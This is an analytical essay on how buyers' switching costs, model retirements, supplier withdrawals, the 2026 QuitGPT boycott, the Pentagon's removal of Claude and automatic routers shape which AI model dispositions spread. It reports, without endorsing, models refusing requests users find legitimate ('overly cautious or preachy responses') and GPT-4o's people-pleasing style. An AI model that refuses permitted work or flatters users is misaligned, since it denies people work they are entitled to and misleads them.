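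Because of the weighting, a small developer can also change a great deal and hardly affect the average, just as a parent with few offspring adds little to the transmission part in Frank's account. If a developer with 2% of the market raised its caution from 0.2 to 0.9, the average would rise by only 0.014. A's much smaller change lowered the average by nearly four times as much.

### Slow switching and training decisions

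A's gain of 4 points matches the first period of the worked model, in which the developer with the preferred values gained 4 points when moving was free and 0.54 points when the switching cost was 2. A gain of 0.54 points would add only 0.002 to the average caution, while A's new version would still reduce it by 0.051, because A has about half the market either way. To cancel the buyers' effect, A's next version would have to be about 0.03 less cautious if moving is free, but a drop of 0.005 is more than enough if the switching cost is 2.

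Even when A reaches its long-run share of 61.6%, with a caution of 0.7, average caution is 0.585, still below its starting level. So when switching is slow, a developer's decision about how to train its next model can outweigh the effect of all its customers' choices.

The developer's decision could also go the other way. If A's next version scored 0.9, the average would rise by 0.054 on top of what buyers had added. Lock-in gives the developer's choice more weight relative to the buyers', whether that choice raises or lowers the average. The drop of 0.1 is also invented. A real estimate would require giving each developer's successive versions the same test of caution and knowing each developer's share of use.

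Economists have made this kind of split for productivity, where the data are better. Holm reports that most studies find that shifts of resources between firms contribute relatively little to productivity growth. One study, however, attributed to such shifts 85% of the growth in output per hour worked in American manufacturing from 1977 to 1982. Holm also argues that the usual method understates their contribution because it mishandles the movement of workers between industries. The parallel with AI models is loose, because firms have good reason to become more productive, while a developer has no such standing reason to make its models more or less cautious.

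Neither part of the equation identifies a cause. If A had gained its 4 points by cutting prices, the first part would still be 0.016, and none of it would be value-based selection. Frank points out that this first part, the selection term, describes how a trait was associated with success. Andersen points out that the second part can also contain selection, among the units inside a firm. Suppose A's score of 0.8 was the average of two equally used models, scoring 0.9 and 0.7. If all customers moved to the lower-scoring model because it was cheaper, A's score would fall to 0.7 without any retraining.

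### When a model is retired

The threshold rule, $a + v > s$, treats staying put as free. Once a developer retires a buyer's model, staying also costs her something, because her prompts and tests have to work with the replacement. Write $r$ for that cost. She now moves if

$$a + v > s - r .$$

The earlier firm would have to spend $600 to switch and values a rival's dispositions at $50, so before the retirement it would have switched only if the rival also saved it more than $550. If adapting to the developer's own replacement costs $400, switching costs only $200 more than staying, and a saving of just over $150 is enough. The firm cares about values no more than before, but the extra cost of acting on its preference is much lower.

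Some retirements could bring the costs of staying and switching close together. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. A firm that uses one of these models will not be able to fine-tune OpenAI's next model in the same way, so it will have to rework its system whether it stays with OpenAI or switches.

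For someone who subscribes to a chat assistant, $r$ is close to zero. The provider replaces the model in the application she already uses, and moving to a rival takes as much effort as before, so a forced upgrade gives her a reason to leave only if she dislikes the new model enough. Retirements should therefore lead firms to act on their preferences about values more than consumers do.

The developer can make it easier for buyers to stay by making the new model work with their old prompts, giving long notice, or keeping the old model's manner.

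### GPT-4o

The best-known retirement affected consumers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. Only paying subscribers regained access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing and says some users had become attached to it.

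According to OpenAI (2026), those subscribers objected because they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The first reason is a switching cost and the second is a preference about the model's disposition, but a single complaint could reflect both.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. OpenAI said that by then the vast majority of use had shifted to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On its face, the figure suggests that very few people cared about the old model's manner once they had tried the new ones.

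But the figure understates the preference, perhaps by a lot. Only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI doesn't state whether the 0.1% is a share of all users or of those who had the choice. If it is a share of all users, and one user in twenty paid, 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o chose it each day. Someone who used it twice a week would count on only some days, and someone who preferred it slightly but not enough to change the setting wouldn't count at all. Subscribers who cared most may have cancelled before January, which would also lower the figure.

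OpenAI reported that use had moved to GPT-5.2, its own newer model, but did not say how many people had left for another developer. So the figures can't separate people who came to like GPT-5.2, people who accepted it because it was the default, and people who went elsewhere. A developer that wanted to know whether it had lost customers because of values could compare cancellations among GPT-4o's regular users with cancellations among similar subscribers who had used other models.

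People who wanted the old model could still use it through the API for a while, since OpenAI made no change there at the time. They needed an account billed by use and another application to chat through, and they had to do without ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. A user with a strong preference could do this, but for most people it would be a much larger step than choosing a model from a menu.

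OpenAI credits the objections with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, to which it added a choice of base styles, such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth became partly a setting rather than a property of one model. But OpenAI controls the settings as well as the models, and it retires models quickly. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

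### When a supplier withdraws access

A model can also disappear from a product while its developer still sells it elsewhere. In May 2026 GitHub removed all of Google's Gemini models from the version of Copilot Chat on its website and kept models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GitHub said in *Updates to available models in Copilot on web* (2026) that it did this to make responses more consistent and reliable. A user who liked Gemini's manner had to switch models or use Gemini elsewhere. If she stayed, Gemini lost share for a reason unrelated to her preferences.

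Rivalry between developers has caused two sharper cases of withdrawn access, both in coding tools. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of the company's direct access to Claude models with a few days' notice. Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access.

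The second case lasted longer and ended similarly. Cursor is a coding program that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI was ending Cursor's access to its models because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The document cites a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor after the change of owner. Until the shutoff, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it had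 but get no new ones.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting another deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's most capable model, Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement puts stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic mentions unconfirmed speculation that it wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

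OpenAI kept supplying its models, so nobody could observe where Cursor's users would have gone without them. The number of users affected would probably have been modest. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic, though he had a reason to make the loss sound small. Forkast reports his figure but argues that it hides the disruption for the programmers affected.

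On a help page, OpenAI told Cursor users who wanted to keep its models to connect their own API accounts or to install Codex, its coding assistant, inside Cursor. Some had little to set up because they already subscribed to OpenAI. YipitData, which analyses purchase receipts from a panel of American consumers, found that 10.7% of paying Cursor users had a direct OpenAI subscription between September 2025 and February 2026, and 37.4% paid Anthropic directly. The receipts don't show which service people mainly used. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that developers using their own keys would be outside Cursor's managed choice of models.

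These programmers had to choose between keeping their model and keeping their tool. A coding tool is a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, permissions and instructions, and a programmer may have spent months adjusting hers. Picking another model from Cursor's menu takes seconds, while moving to a new harness can take days. A programmer who mildly preferred the manner of OpenAI's models would probably have kept the tool and switched models, so her attachment to the harness would have determined which dispositions she worked with.

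The length of notice also matters, because buyers' values can affect a forced switch only if they have time to see how the alternatives differ. OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks, long enough for a firm to try several replacements and compare how they behave. Windsurf's users had a few days, and in that time most people would take whatever works and is already available.

### Would customers leave if a model's character changed?

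One objection to the Price example is that a developer that knows some customers chose its model for its manner will avoid changing that manner for fear of losing them. If so, the second part of the equation stays small, and buyers loyal to the developer get much the same dispositions as buyers loyal to the dispositions themselves.

GPT-4o offers some support. OpenAI gave way within a day, kept the model for another six months, and made its successors warmer. It acted on complaints, since its account mentions feedback but not cancellations. Even customers who would find it very expensive to leave can complain easily, so switching costs don't silence buyers completely. The influence of complaints appears in the second part of the equation, as a change within the developer's models, so anyone who looked only at market shares would miss it.

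But the same responsiveness can change behavior that other customers wanted. In its January announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", again because users had asked. Anyone who had chosen ChatGPT for its caution stood to get less of it. Companies are more likely to hear complaints about refusals, because users who are glad of a warning seldom write in about it.

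Fear of losing customers has a similar bias, because it makes a developer focus on those who can leave. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers. 600 like its model's caution, but each values it at $50 and would have to spend $600 to move. Another 100 dislike the caution and could move for nothing, and the rest don't mind. The developer may lose those 100 if the model stays cautious, but would keep everyone if the model became bolder. The developer therefore has a reason to drop the caution, even though six times as many customers like it as dislike it.

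Even customers who can move freely may have no better option. Competition protects a disposition such as caution only when some rival offers at least as much of it. In the Price example, A's new version scores 0.7 and B's model scores 0.4, so a buyer who wants caution still does best with A. A's score could fall to 0.4 before she had any reason to leave on that ground.

Customers also have to notice the change. Weidener and colleagues used hundreds of specialised requests to find the decline in Claude Opus 4.7, a kind of test most customers never run. Customers would soon notice a colder tone, as GPT-4o's users did, but might take months to notice that a model had become worse at judging which requests to refuse.

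New customers also put some pressure on developers. Those who expect to stay for years care about lasting dispositions, which gives a developer a reason to build a reputation for keeping its models' character. So the objection probably holds for abrupt changes in manner that many people notice and dislike. It is much weaker for gradual changes and for traits that show only on rare requests. It is weakest where customers find it hard to leave, which is also where their choices shift market shares least. A firm that needs a disposition to last can download an open-weight model and keep running the same version, which no developer can then change, but the firm gives up the improvements in later versions.

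## When buyers try to leave a developer over its values

Two episodes in 2026 give better evidence about buyers leaving a developer than OpenAI's figures on GPT-4o, which don't show how many people left over the loss of a model they liked. Both grew out of the same dispute over how the US military could use Anthropic's Claude. The government gave up Claude because Anthropic refused the military's terms, and many consumers turned against OpenAI for accepting them.

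### The dispute and the boycott

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense in the summer of 2025, and Claude became the first model on the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. OpenAI completed its own deal for classified systems late the same day, according to Singh's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (2026).

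The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026) traces the QuitGPT boycott of OpenAI to early February. Its organisers objected to $25 million in political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. They urged people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and try alternatives, including Claude and Gemini.

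These buyers objected to OpenAI's conduct, not to how ChatGPT behaved. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe on 28 February had no reason to expect a different answer from the day before. Switching to Claude over OpenAI's conduct is therefore not value-based selection in the strict sense, because the buyers weren't choosing between the models' dispositions. But they still got Claude's disposition, so its readiness to warn users could spread without any of them having asked for it, just as a low refusal rate could spread in a price war.

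### From a complaint to a lasting move

A person can prefer a rival assistant without acting on it. She can also announce that she will leave, try the rival, pay for it and use it every day, and still keep her old assistant. Most published figures on the boycott measure only one of these steps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates for several of them from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps.

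| Step | Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining | One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Up 775% on 28 February, then doubled on 1 March |
| Removing the old app | US uninstalls of ChatGPT | Up 295% on 28 February; about three times the usual level through 3 March |
| Trying the rival | US downloads of Claude | Up 37% on 27 February and another 51% on 28 February |
| Paying the rival | Subscription revenue inside the Claude app | Up 28% and then 25% on the same two days |
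| Using the rival | Daily US users of Claude | Up 12%, 5% and 8% on the three days to 1 March |
| Using the old app less | Daily US users of ChatGPT | Down 2% on the previous week |

The changes were smaller for steps that demanded more of users. Claude's downloads doubled in two days and its subscription revenue rose 60%, but its daily users rose about 27% in three days. Uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day, but its number of users hardly changed.

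A large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve few users. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, four days at three times that rate would remove 0.6% of users instead of 0.2%. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and the user can still open ChatGPT in a browser. Lee reports a sharper fall of 17% in visits to ChatGPT's website, but she compares Sunday 1 March with Monday 23 February, so part of the fall may be the usual weekend drop.

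BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 2.5 million people left ChatGPT, but doesn't explain how they were counted. 9to5Mac reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers by late February. If BGR's figure is right, about 0.3% of users left, or 5% of subscribers if all of them were subscribers.

A loss that small could still matter a lot to Anthropic. Lee estimates that ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%.

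Apple doesn't publish download counts, so tracking companies have to estimate them, and they disagree on the details. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads on 2 March. Appfigures puts that two days earlier, according to Singh. Apptopia's monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), still shows ChatGPT ahead on both days of that weekend.

### How long the movement lasted

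Claude took first place in the US App Store on 28 February. ChatGPT was back on top by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026), which concludes that the surge followed the news and did not change consumers' habits for long. But the ranking mostly reflects how fast an app gains new downloads, so Claude could have lost first place even if every new user kept using it daily.

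Apptopia's estimates of daily use show a different pattern. They cover the seven largest chatbot apps in the US, and each figure is one app's share of the seven apps' daily users.

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

In May Claude had roughly 17%, and its gains continued for at least two months after the headlines. The dispute didn't start these gains. Claude reached the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertisement that played on OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. Apptopia attributes most of Claude's success to a better product and to its advertising, and says that its growth began in late January. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that Similarweb, which measures web traffic,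 also warned that politics might not explain the whole rise in downloads.

ChatGPT's share doesn't show a clear effect of the boycott either. OpenAI signed the Pentagon deal in the last day or so of February. ChatGPT's share fell by about three points from February to March, but it had fallen by about the same amount from January to February. It had been falling since the previous August, when it stood at 57%, and Gemini had gained most of what it lost. Apptopia also found that ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March. The boycott may have helped Claude without much hurting ChatGPT, because Claude could also draw on people who used other apps or none.

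Most plausibly, the dispute led many people to try Claude sooner than they would have, and those who stayed did so mainly because they liked it. Claude's share rose more in March than in any other month in the table, which is hard to explain without the publicity. But Anthropic was also improving and advertising its product at the time, and nobody has published a survey of why the new users came and whether they stayed.

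### Keeping both

Most of the new Claude users seem to have kept ChatGPT. Apptopia estimates that 58.3% of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in January, and 65.8% in May. Over the same period, the share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of where Claude's growth came from. If ChatGPT had 100 users in both months, Claude had about 2.4 in January, of whom 1.4 also used ChatGPT, and about 5.6 in May, of whom 3.7 did. Of the 3.2 users Claude gained, 2.3, or about seven in ten, also used ChatGPT. The other three in ten include people who had left ChatGPT and people who had never used it.

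The estimate probably exaggerates loyalty to ChatGPT. These overlap figures imply that Claude had about 6% as many users as ChatGPT, while Apptopia's daily figures put it above 40%. This is probably because the overlap figures include occasional users, and ChatGPT has many more of them. Someone who moved nearly all her questions to Claude in March but opened ChatGPT once in May would count as using both.

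For consumers, "switching" often meant adding a second app. That took a few minutes, and Anthropic's memory import tool had just made it easier. People using the free version of ChatGPT had little to gain by giving it up. Because moving was easy, even a mild objection could lead people to try Claude, but they could also easily keep both apps.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was revising the terms to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans and use by intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI changed course before public figures showed any large loss of users. It may have feared that more users would leave, or Altman may have cared about the criticism itself.

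### The government's seven months

Trump's order required most agencies to stop using Claude at once, but it gave the Pentagon six months because military platforms already depended on it, PBS reports. The deadline fell in late August. Before the order, an official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, since other developers were behind on specialised government uses.

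The order makes the case useful for judging switching costs, because the Pentagon's staff no longer had a choice about leaving. Any further delay came from either the work of switching or their reluctance to do it.

Air Force Times (2026) carried a Reuters report on both, based largely on anonymous interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. The hardest system to change was Maven, the software company Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing military targets. It relied on prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Microsoft Excel.

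As at Verint, nobody in the report complained about the work of connecting to a new model. The time went into reworking prompts and agents and getting approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Other people obeyed because they feared for their careers. But Fortune (2026) reported that some contractors were already cutting ties with Anthropic in the first week of March.

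The removal ran late, and accounts of it conflict. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools for unclassified work only on 31 August, after months of security tests. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, then told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

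On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a story reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. But several people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and sources described it as part of Maven. Michael had an interest in reporting progress, and the BBC's sources were mostly former officials and contractors, who may not have known the system's latest state. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he made a narrower claim than the department had made to the BBC. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that it didn't use Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refuses.

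If the October date is right, the removal took a little over seven months and finished more than five weeks late. That is shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had predicted for certification alone, perhaps because, as Vincent reports, the department fast-tracked the work. Seven months overstates the technical difficulty, because some staff were stalling and the war with Iran began the day after the order. It also leaves out burdens such as the hours people spent in Excel. Few ordinary firms would face the same security checks, though they would also generally lack a presidential order to force the change.

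The people affected disagree about whether the replacements are better. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often answered the same question differently each time. Both could be right, since the models changed between March and September. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which couldn't run agents or connect to an inbox, so most of the difference may come from the harness rather than the model.

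### Terms of use and refusals

The government objected mainly to Anthropic's conduct, as the boycotters had objected to OpenAI's. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms of service forbade uses such as weapons development and battlefield management. A developer can write such terms even if its model would help with either task when asked.

But the model's own refusals also played a part. The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A California court struck down one designation in August, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority cited tasks Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases. They also relied on Anthropic's ability to change the model through training and updates. In their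 view, a buyer has to consider both how a model behaves today and who controls how it will behave later.

### Who decides and who does the work

The threshold rule, $a + v > s$, assumes that one buyer weighs the value of a move against the switching cost. That fits a consumer who left ChatGPT, since she made the decision and did the work herself. At the Pentagon, officials made the decision, and contractors and technical staff had to rebuild the workflows, many against their own preference. People who care about a developer's values but don't do the work of leaving it may order a move that those doing the work would have rejected.

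In ordinary firms, the person who objects to a developer probably often lacks the authority to leave it. An employee may dislike a developer's conduct or how its model behaves, but she can't move the company's prompts and permissions on her own authority. If the technology department makes the decision, it may not share her objection, and it will have to do the work of switching.

Strength of feeling mattered less for consumers, who could easily act on a mild dislike, while the Pentagon needed an order, a deadline and seven months to leave Claude. But consumers also changed less, since most of those who took up Claude seem to have kept ChatGPT, whereas the Pentagon gave up Claude for nearly everything. Both groups tried to keep the option of returning. Some who cancelled ChatGPT said online that they might come back, and officials and contractors debated whether to remove Claude in a way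 that would let them restore it quickly. The Pentagon also remained interested in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The two movements also pushed in opposite directions. Consumers used Claude more because Anthropic had refused the military, and the government gave its work to OpenAI, Google and xAI for the same reason. Measuring only the total use of each developer's models would capture the net result and miss much of what buyers did on principle.

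### Are these cases a poor guide to ordinary choices?

Journalists cover boycotts and presidential orders because they are rare, so the coverage may make value-driven switching look more common than it is.

The QuitGPT campaign is a rough test of how much publicity matters. It ran for about three weeks before the Pentagon deal, in protest at the donations and the immigration agency. Lee's estimates of ChatGPT's US downloads show an average daily change of +2% over the 30 days to 27 February, with no sign that the campaign was putting people off. Uninstalls rose sharply only when the Pentagon deal was in the news. Users may have objected more to the deal than to the earlier grievances, but news of it also reached people who had never heard of QuitGPT.

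News coverage makes it easier to compare developers and find an alternative. In late February, millions of people learned at once that OpenAI and Anthropic differed on military use, and which app to try instead. Ordinary differences in models' dispositions don't get this attention, so the boycott is probably a poor guide to how many people act on a model's values in a normal month. It is a better guide to what happens after people decide to try a rival, because news coverage doesn't make the old app any harder to keep.

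But users also commonly leave quietly. Apptopia estimated ChatGPT's churn, the share of users who stop using it, at 25% in February, the lowest of any app it tracked. Some of those users may have left because of how ChatGPT behaved, but the churn rate doesn't show their reasons.

Surveys of firms also reveal little about why they switch. The Zapier, IBM and Stacklok figures described earlier cover only how hard it is to move. Companies in the a16z survey gave trust as a reason to prefer their existing suppliers. That trust might include trust in a supplier's values, but it might equally mean trust in its security record or its chances of staying in business. None of these results separates firms that disliked a model's behaviour from firms that wanted a cheaper or more accurate one.

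Anthropic's accounts give indirect evidence on business customers. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the number that had spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, a period that includes the whole dispute. The Pentagon contract, at its maximum of $200 million, was worth about 1% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. If businesses avoided Anthropic because of the government's objections, the overall growth hid the effect.

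Growth in total spending can hide the loss of customers who object to a developer's values. For every $100 Anthropic's customers had spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who had left or cut back, was spending about $900 by September. If they had all spent the same amount at first, half could have left over Anthropic's values, as long as the rest were spending 18 times as much as before.

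Business customers seem able to react when they have a reason to. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that many have no long contract and could cut their spending at any time. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames a spell of weaker models, writing that people disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. This is his interpretation, and "disliked" could refer to how the models behaved as well as to how good they were. If he is right, ordinary customers responded to a change in the models within a few months, without a boycott. If a firm quietly dropped Opus because it refused too many requests, that would add to the same slowdown, and nobody could distinguish it from the firms that left for a more capable model.

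## How routing works and whose goals it follows

A firm that finds Opus too quick to refuse can keep it for the work it does well and send the rest to another model. It can also let software choose the model for each request. How much the firm's dislike of refusals affects that choice then depends on what the software's designers built it to maximise.

### Four things called routing

A person who picks a model from a menu is routing by hand, as ChatGPT's subscribers did when they chose GPT-4o. If she opens the menu, she can act on any preference, including one about a model's manner.

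A firm can instead write rules that assign tasks to models. LiteLLM makes software that sits between a firm's applications and the models they use. With LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]*, the firm chooses the models for each tier, such as cheap ones for simple questions and stronger ones for hard tasks, and the software picks a tier for each request. Or the firm can sort requests by subject, writing sample requests for each route. LiteLLM compares embeddings of the samples and each new request, then uses the route with the most similar sample if the similarity passes a threshold. A firm that likes how one model handles upset customers could write a route that sends every complaint to that model.

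A learned router is a program that predicts, from past requests and results, which model will do well enough on a new request, so nobody has to write a rule for each kind of task. The usual aim is to save money, and The Indian Express reports that companies are turning to routing to control their AI bills.

Routing can also mean choosing among companies that host the same model. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how OpenRouter measures each host's price after discounts for cached text, its speed, the wait before an answer starts, how often it fails or turns requests away, and whether its tool calls are well formed. Most traffic goes to the hosts that score close to the best, and OpenRouter picks among them at random in proportion to their shares. This moves money between hosting companies but has almost no effect on model dispositions, and buyers can exclude hosts that run a compressed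 copy of the model.

OpenRouter's automatic router first chooses a model and then a host for it. Only the choice of model affects which dispositions spread.

### Cascades and learned routers

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) argue for saving money this way, mainly through a cascade. Each request goes to a cheap model first, and a small scoring program rates how reliable the answer looks. If the score is too low, the request goes on to a more expensive model. On a test of what news headlines implied for the price of gold, the cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 98% lower cost. On two other tests it saved roughly 60% to 75%.

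The saving depends on how often the cheap model's answer passes. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.004 a request, an expensive one $0.020, and a fraction $e$ of requests has to go on to the expensive model. The average cost is

$$0.004 + 0.020\,e .$$

If 30% of requests go on to the expensive model, the average cost is $0.010, half the price of using that model for everything. If more than 80% go on, the cascade costs more than using the expensive model alone. Users whose requests go on also wait for two answers instead of one.

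*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the double wait by choosing a model before any model answers. Its routers learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. For each request, the router estimates the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and uses the strong model only if that probability passes a threshold. Buyers can raise the threshold to spend less. In some tests, routing this way cut costs by more than half without losing quality.

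Chatbot Arena's voters could prefer an answer because it was friendlier or didn't lecture them, so a router trained on their votes gives some weight to a model's disposition. But that weight reflects the voters' tastes, and a buyer who wants a blunt or cautious model can't add her own preferences.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2025) combined the two methods in a system that, after each answer, can stop or try any other model instead of following a fixed order. The simpler system in *Beyond GPT-5* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted sample questions into groups, recorded the accuracy and cost of eight leading models on each group, and sent each new question to the model with the best combined score for its group. Across six benchmarks, it matched GPT-5 at medium effort, the best single model, at 27% lower cost. When set to favour accuracy,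 it beat GPT-5 by 7%. Benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, so the warmth of a model's answers doesn't affect its score.

### One routing decision

Dekoninck and colleagues describe a common rule. The router gives each model $i$ the score

$$S_i = q_i - \lambda c_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the quality it predicts for the answer, $c_i$ is the cost in dollars, and $\lambda$ sets how much quality is worth giving up to save a dollar. The model with the highest score gets the request.

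Suppose $\lambda$ is 5. Model X has a predicted quality of 0.90 at $0.020, and model Y has 0.84 at $0.004. X scores $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$ and Y scores $0.84 - 0.02 = 0.82$, so Y gets the request.

Suppose the buyer prefers X's disposition. A router that took this into account would add a term $v$ to X's score, and X would win if $v$ were more than 0.02. With $\lambda$ at 5, that is worth 0.4 cents a request, so a firm with 100,000 such requests a month would have to value X's disposition at more than $400 a month for X to win. If the router has no such term, it would send all of these requests to Y even if the firm valued X's disposition at $10,000 a month.

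The firm could rule out Y, but it would then lose Y even for requests where it would rather use it. Suppose both models have a predicted quality of 0.95 on an easier request. X scores 0.85 and Y scores 0.93, so X now scores 0.08 lower than Y instead of 0.02 lower. A firm willing to give up 0.05 in score to use X would want X for the harder request and Y for the easier one. It would get X for both if it ruled out Y, and Y for both if it left the router alone.

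The result also depends on $\lambda$, which somebody has to set. The two models tie on the harder request when $\lambda$ is 3.75, and X wins when it is lower. A buyer who chooses a cheaper setting may therefore unintentionally change which dispositions she gets.

### What OpenRouter's automatic router optimises

Customers use OpenRouter's Auto Router by entering its name where they would normally name a model. The name has stayed the same since the start of 2025, but what the router optimises for has changed at least twice.

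On 1 January 2025, OpenRouter's *Happy New Year! Introducing a new Auto Router* (2025) announced a version of its router that chose among 19 models, "optimizing for quality". OpenRouter was also testing a routing model from another company, Not Diamond.

In August 2026 OpenRouter replaced this with a router that follows other customers' choices. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* describes how a small program sorts each request into one of about 30 kinds of task, such as fixing code or customer support. The router then looks up which models OpenRouter's customers spent the most on for that task over the past seven days. The buyer's cost setting determines a price band, and the router sends the request to the leading model within it. OpenRouter compared the default setting with the old router's default on five tests.

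| Test | Old router | New router |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 86.6% for $393 | 85.2% for $141 |
| Banking tasks for agents | 21.0% for $320 | 20.6% for $156 |
| Web search | 53.1% for $32 | 61.6% for $31 |
| Research questions | 43.2% for $147 | 62.9% for $276 |
| Questions about code | 30.4% for $464 | 30.4% for $297 |

OpenRouter's new router did about as well or better for less money on every test except research, where it scored much higher but cost nearly twice as much. These are OpenRouter's own tests, and none of them measures how a model behaves.

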